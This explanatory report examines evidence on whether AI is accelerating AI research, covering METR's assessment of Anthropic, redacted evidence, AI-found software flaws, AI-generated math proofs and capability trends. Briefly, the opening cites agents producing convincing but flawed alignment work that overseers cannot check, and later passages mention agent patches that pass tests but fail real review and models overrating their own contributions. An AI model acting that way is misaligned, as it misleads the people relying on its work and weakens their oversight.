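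The difference could also leave safety research behind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard for people to check. Agents could produce convincing but seriously flawed work on these tasks, and developers would wrongly believe that their next system was safe. Chen and colleagues' study avoids much of this problem because the ten failures it covers already had benchmarks. A new kind of failure would have none, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

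### Trials that outlast their models

Trials take so long that the models they test are often out of date before the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The speedup on Anthropic's training-code test rose from 3 times to 52 times in 11 months, and a large trial takes nearly as long to recruit for, run and analyse. Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to repeat their tests with newer models when they published.

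Repeating a trial with every new model would be expensive, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that the results would be hard to compare because each group of participants has different skills. METR's second trial had this problem, since its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects than the original 16 programmers. A company can, however, rerun an automatic test with the same task on the day it finishes a model. The most recent measurements therefore tend to come from the kind of work that AI does best.

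## Measurements inside AI companies

Trials measure how long single tasks take, but AI companies keep records of the whole process of developing each new model. These records cover how much compute each training run used, how many people worked on it and how well the finished model scored. Outsiders rarely see them, so most public figures on how AI speeds up AI research come from the companies themselves. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its use of AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this for themselves.

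### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training in each area, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. It also includes staff numbers, notes on which people had made which advances, the amount of code each team produced, and spending on AI agents over time. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a range of topics agreed beforehand, which left out the most sensitive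 ones. Two Anthropic researchers, who in METR's view know more than anyone else there about measuring the speed-up, met the team often and collected much of the data.

METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this access was still restricted for Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR therefore relied heavily on numbers Anthropic had produced. It could question them and compare them with one another, but it had little opportunity to generate its own.

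### Two slopes on one graph

The main published figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. This lets analysts compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

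To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a bend. Here the bend is at October 2025. Then

acceleration = points gained per year after the bend ÷ points gained per year before it

METR found an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after the bend as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes two years of progress at the old pace. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't process photos. By late 2025, Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a messaging app.

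The result depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026.

The unreleased models also help to rule out a single jump in capability. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that Anthropic made such a jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. In that case, later models would have improved at the old rate from a higher level, but the unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate.

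METR also tried other ways of doing the calculation:

| Models or method | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Main estimate, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (could be nearer 1.3 or 3) |

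### Why METR is less sure than its index

A confidence interval covers the scatter of the scores around the two lines, but not the possibility that two lines are the wrong shape for the data or that the index is a poor measure of capability. METR has to allow for both possibilities in its overall judgement, and it also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. This is why METR would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Team members disagreed, although most ended up thinking that the pace had roughly doubled.

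METR had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and past progress has depended on ever more compute. Some other input would have to grow a great deal to overcome both.

The weakest part of the 1.9 figure may be the slope before October 2025. Because the calculation divides by that slope, underestimating it would overstate the acceleration. In the invented example, if the true early rate had been 19 points a year instead of 14, the acceleration would be 1.4, which is also what METR got when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two readings of this result. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other developers could be misleading.

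The early rate could also have been low because Anthropic was behind. Ramez Naam argues that much of its publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. A company that is behind can learn from what others have published, and it will improve faster than they do until it catches up. This could account for some of the rise in late 2025, but it explains less the longer the fast pace lasts, because a company can't gain this way once it reaches the front.

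Another doubt is that the index mostly covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade and on which AI improves most easily. Such grading can be misleading. METR's *Notes* describe software changes written by AI agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

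That shows that benchmarks overstate what a model can do, but not that they overstate how fast it improves. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work both last year and this year, the growth rate would be unaffected. It would be too high only if the gap between tests and real work were widening. Anthropic has some evidence that the gap is not widening. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But the figure is the company's own, and even loosely specified coding is easier to check than a decision about which research to pursue.

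METR's estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

### Compute, staff, data or AI

More training compute makes models better, but it would explain an upward bend in an index of this kind only if compute growth had sped up. Anthropic has been adding compute all along, and the index rises in a straight line when compute grows by the same factor every year.

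Cunningham and colleagues found that each additional point on Epoch's index has corresponded to about 15% more training compute. By a rough calculation, a gain of 15 points a year therefore requires compute and better algorithms together to improve by a factor of about 8 each year, and a gain of 30 points a year requires a factor of about 66. If algorithms contributed a factor of 3 in both cases, training compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year instead of less than threefold. METR saw Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

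As Rodriguez explains, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the rise, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. A new set of training data, for instance, raises the next model's score once, so the company would need to find an equally good set for every later model to keep progress at double speed. AI assistance is a better explanation because it increases with each new model. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

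It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If the pace has doubled, for example, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number. The remaining evidence is largely indirect: training compute does not explain the rise, staff report large gains, and the timing fits. Employees also told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working by itself, though METR saw signs that work done wholly by AI would soon play a larger role.

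The best challenge to this attribution comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. METR's best-supported published finding covers only training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

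But the two explanations overlap, because some of the money is spent on running AI agents. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents and they do useful research, an economist can attribute the result to higher spending, while METR can attribute it to AI. METR's approach makes more sense for this part of the budget if the question is whether AI speeds up its own development. It does not work for extra experiments that people would have run anyway. Outsiders would need a breakdown of Anthropic's spending by purpose, before and after October 2025, to settle the matter. METR had at least some of this information, but it is not public.

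METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a lack of new algorithms, training data or compute for experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is a useful check on economic models that predict a severe shortage of compute for experiments. However, METR does not have much confidence in the finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

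### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers than METR does. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable unreleased model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

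METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May 2026, METR had made similar complaints about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared in the meantime.

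Nobody knows exactly what a number like 12 means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* looks at an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and suggests a strict definition. On this definition, the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its staff could instead do everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. An employee answering a poll may instead be thinking of the tasks that AI helps with most, or comparing the amount of code written.

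There is nevertheless an argument that the polls may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She argues, for three reasons, that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that.

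First, researchers improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress. Suppose that growing compute and better algorithms each supplied half of the old progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to supply three times as much progress as before to double the total. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

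Second, research needs compute for experiments. In the simplest model, which gives labour and compute equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour. To find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast, the company would need the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10 after several months of this, close to the 12 that staff report.

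The match shows that the staff's figure is compatible with METR's, but not that it is correct, because her calculation assumes that the doubling is real and that AI caused it. The result also changes a lot with METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which is within METR's plausible range, and compute again supplied half of the old progress, then algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, and the labour needed at the start falls to about 2.6 times.

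### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published its main conclusions freely, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Publishing it might therefore not have settled the argument, but would have allowed other experts to take part.

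Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that concern METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks.

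The argument about a roadmap is reasonable for technical methods, such as a new way of training models, but weaker for totals. A rival would learn little about how to build a better model from the number of experiments Anthropic ran each month or a breakdown of its budget into broad categories, yet these figures would help outsiders test the 80% estimate. Nobody outside the two organizations can tell how many of the redactions cover methods and how many cover totals. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published detailed data on how well AI performs its research tasks. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the assessment at all, and wants Congress to ask for the full version.

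Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an earlier example of how much a public version can leave out. In it, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

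METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

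The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters because Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards once progress doubled, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already reached that point. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Readers of the public version could not have known that the company's best estimate was so close to the threshold.

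### Shares of code and shares of research

AI companies also publish figures of their own, which count different things:

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| Google, April 2025 | Well over 30% | New code in which people accepted suggestions from AI |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Code written by Claude that the company merged into its software |
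| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Merged code per engineer per day, compared with the years before AI agents |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Milestone reached | An "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction |

The two Google figures use slightly different definitions. One covers code that AI generated, while the other covers code in which a person accepted an AI suggestion, which may have been only part of the code. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's.

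The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much code is written in total. Anthropic's two code figures together imply that the company now merges eight lines for every line an engineer used to merge, and that Claude writes more than six of those eight. At most one of Claude's lines could replace a line an engineer would have written, so most of its code must be additional. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

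The share of research that Claude leads comes closer to measuring who does the research. It rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. However, the company used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate its own part in a project. The share also does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would, by Amdahl's law, be only 1.35 times as fast. If the pace has really doubled, much of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people lead, which agrees with what employees told METR. McCandlish also cited METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

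OpenAI's research intern milestone is harder to assess because the company both defined and measured it. A system could meet the definition by completing some tasks that take a few days while failing many much shorter ones. The useful figure for assessing this is how often AI succeeds at tasks of each length.

### Tasks of nine and sixteen minutes

OpenAI published such figures for January to July 2026 in September, covering real work that its researchers gave to AI, and extended them in November. Naam read the first set as showing almost no growth in the length of task that AI could do reliably. His November analysis, which uses the longer series and OpenAI's revised method, shows that the length is growing, but much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts would predict. He estimates that AI at OpenAI can do tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, after adjusting for unclear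 or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. The equivalent figure at Google, which has published data for only one period, is about nine minutes.

Estimates of task length based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the material, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, benchmarks would overstate the length of real tasks about three- or fourfold. At the rate benchmark results have been improving, performance on real tasks would then lag by less than a year. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. If so, benchmark progress has become a worse guide to progress in real research, and METR's doubling could partly reflect what the index measures.

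The data do not quite establish this, because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, people hand over tasks they would once have done themselves. A 15-minute task in October may therefore be harder than a 15-minute task in January, and the success rate can stay level while the model gets much better. The figures also count only work AI finishes without help, while at Anthropic most of the speed-up seems to come from AI assisting people. OpenAI could find out how much the choice of tasks matters by running its newest model on the tasks its researchers assigned in January.

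## The public record of discoveries and software

Outsiders cannot check most of what AI companies report about their own speed, but anyone can count published proofs, newly reported software flaws and released programs. If AI speeds up a whole field, these counts should start to rise faster. In 2026 the counts of reported software flaws and claimed solutions to old mathematical problems did rise faster, while public records for the efficiency of algorithms mostly kept to their old pace. The counts need careful reading because people still have to check each result, and a field can produce many more papers or programs without producing much more that anyone uses.

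### Flaws, theorems and algorithms

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, written for METR, Cunningham and Rush (2026) collected all the public series of discoveries they could find. They plotted each one over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. Because this method uses the total rate of discoveries, it also picks up those whose authors used AI without mentioning it. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

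The clearest acceleration is in computer security, where researchers search programs for flaws that an attacker could use:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 18 |
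| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

Few of the flaws disclosed by Microsoft and Firefox are credited to AI. Some people who found flaws may not have mentioned using AI, and some companies may have searched harder with older methods because they feared attackers would use AI. Many of the new flaws are also minor. Of the 15 in cURL that were credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45%. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the difference may not last.

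Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, some of which predate useful AI. Cunningham and Rush found three problems on five well-known lists that people had solved at least partly with AI in 2026. They consider this weak evidence because solutions are rare. One of the lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, has 100 problems, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025, so one or two extra solutions could easily be chance.

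The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems. The number solved each year rose in 2026, as did the number credited to AI, but the yearly number had also risen in 2024 for reasons that Cunningham and Rush cannot explain. The dates are approximate because each is the year of the paper cited for the solution. A rise may also only mean that people paid for more attempts. Epoch AI's test on 68 open Erdős problems fixes the budget, so a newer model cannot do better just because someone spent more on it.

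As of August 2026, none of the seven series on algorithms had clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit AI with only one tiny speed improvement. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which together account for little of the progress.

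These series are the closest to AI research, and they are flat, which is evidence against the idea that AI is already speeding up its own development. The evidence is weak, because developers have good reason to keep better training methods secret, though some gains have been made public. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found an improvement that cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Spending may also explain part of the difference between fields. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and repairing software flaws.

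### Hundreds of results from one model

The mathematical part of METR's note was out of date within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August and by 21 September claimed that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

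OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so about one attempt in eleven led to a family of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours with failures included, which is still very little for a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

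The number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows with their width n roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best proven value of ω. Six improvements after 2010 reduced it by only 0.0024, to 2.371339, and METR had found the trend flat. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists a manuscript that claims a value of 2.25, which would be about 50 times as much progress as those six improvements combined. Even if the proof is right, computers may not run any faster, because methods of this kind usually save time only on tables far larger than anyone uses.

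OpenAI released many of the proofs in formal versions written for Lean, a proof assistant. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts formal versions for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. A company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Both figures could be right, because one checked manuscript may contain the main result for a group of related manuscripts.

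*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because OpenAI found these problems in its own audit and outside mathematicians had barely started reading.

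The manuscripts are slow to read. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers than they do now. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impression that OpenAI's version felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The proof has a Lean certificate, so it is probably correct, but Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human.

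A burst like this does not establish a lasting rate. A new kind of solver that works through a stock of old problems will solve the ones that suit it first, so it may do worse on the next 4,000. But more claims have followed. On 26 October OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

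### What a proof checker settles

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a proof that passes is no less trustworthy if the model first tried thousands of bad arguments. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

For example, Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If someone leaves "positive" out of the formal statement, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as proof that the statement is false. The code would be correct, but it wouldn't disprove Fermat's theorem. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

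The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a proof and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Less than a week later, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was still 98% or 99% sure that the proof was right.

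Alpöge chose the approach, but he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude supplied. A correct proof is useful even if nobody understands it, because many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof makes all of them certain. But mathematicians also value the problem because they expected a solution to require new ideas that would help elsewhere, and they can use those ideas only after someone has found them in the code.

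OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists took about two weeks to conclude that the formal statement, backed by about a million lines of code, fits the problem, but they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The result covers only the first half of the official problem.

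### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the flow can break down in finite time, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

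OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, and mathematicians assumed that the two contained the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, reported on 6 October that the arguments differ. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem probably still holds, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper.

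Credit is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, were already working on the problem, and they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. On 20 November the two published their own 79-page paper, which claims the stronger result that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had yet checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and they had not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

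The model finished in less than five days, but the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, along with general acceptance by mathematicians.

### When people were already close

A list of discoveries made with AI does not show how much longer they would have taken without it. This question came up in September 2026, when Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that carry out chemical reactions. A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times.

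An experiment can confirm what an enzyme does, but it cannot settle this disagreement over how much Claude contributed. Claude may have saved a few weeks if the group already understood the system and only had to write up the work, or years if the group had been stuck. The group's laboratory notes and a dated record of what it told Claude would be better evidence than the finished result. Until someone compares them, the case should not count as a discovery that AI made alone or as proof that AI added nothing.

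The same problem affects mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

A result that relies on old ideas can still be a real acceleration, though it is less original. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that with ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the problem needed more skilled labour on a known but very complicated approach, and an AI system can supply that labour in quantity. Witten thinks the second half of the problem, for which no such approach exists, is still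 far from a solution.

### More code, more papers

Software is the best field for comparing activity with output, because programmers leave public records of both. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of finished versions released to users rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan summary of the research.

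Amdahl's law could explain why so much coding produced so few releases. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If the testing, design and coordination take as long as before, releases come only 1.3 times as often. Programmers may also have used AI for small changes that never needed a release of their own. Faster testing would increase releases if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

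In a study of 802 developers, He and co-authors found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project, so it is closer to finished work than a line of code is. But someone still has to review it, and a programmer can split one large change into two small ones. The figure is good evidence that developers propose more changes with AI, but not that they produce twice as much useful software.

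Published research has a similar gap. The number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review, almost doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from several fields, published before most of this rise, and found that they did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than earlier papers. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself. Authors were each publishing more papers, but mostly because each paper had more coauthors.

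A study that seemed to trace the benefits of AI from the laboratory to the market has been discredited. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described an AI tool that a large company had supposedly given to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 materials scientists. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%. Leading economists praised the paper, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The company was anonymous, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place.

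### A flaw in the language behind most websites

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, which runs on web servers. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two serious flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* that the FBI advised operators who could not install the fixes immediately to take their sites offline. Several European governments did so, and in Japan the airline ANA and the bank MUFG suspended some services, according to Entre Líneas' *Sitios web de todo el mundo cierran*. Most of the government sites that people rely on, in Britain and elsewhere, kept working or soon returned.

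The flaws had been in PHP's code for more than ten years, and its developers had noticed signs of one of them in 2024. According to Mondo's *Kako je otkrivena velika mana u kodu interneta?*, they could not see how an attacker would use it, and every possible repair carried risks, so they were slow to decide. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later blamed its decision-making and a shortage of people and money. In August 2026, researchers using models from OpenAI and Google showed that an attack was possible. The security company Wiz says that one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken a team of top experts months, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

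Preparing the repairs then took about two months, during which the researchers kept the details secret. Operators needed more time to install the repairs. A security expert quoted by McHugh and Burrows (2026) in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* explained that different kinds of software need different repairs, which operators have to test first. At the end of October, many ordinary websites were probably still unprotected, according to Nikolas Behar, a security professor at the University of San Diego interviewed in KPBS's *Cyber security flaws may put about 70% of websites at risk* (2026).

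In this case AI probably helped the defenders, since it appears to have found the flaws before any attacker did. But that advantage depended on keeping the flaws secret while the maintainers worked, and publishing a repair gives attackers a clue about where to look. OpenAI expects similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". Suppose a small team of maintainers can repair six serious flaws a year and AI finds ten. Even if every finder is honest, the backlog grows by four flaws a year, and attackers with the same models could find those flaws themselves. AI may help write the repairs too, but it cannot install them on equipment that has no way to receive updates. Behar expects such devices to remain vulnerable until their owners replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

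## Capability trends and expert forecasts

Discoveries are a late sign that AI research is speeding up, because people have to check them first. Test scores are available within weeks of a new model's release, so most forecasters start with those. Scores have risen very fast since 2023, and on most measures the rise sped up in 2024. Analysts disagree about how fast scores are rising and whether the rise sped up again in late 2025. Forecasts for when AI will be able to replace human experts range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters define that event differently.

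### From minutes to hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grew more than 250-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
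| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the expanded set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 figures give 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and only 89 days if it starts in 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and by Anthropic come to about four months. Small differences in doubling time become large ones over two years:

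growth over two years = 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 11 hours |
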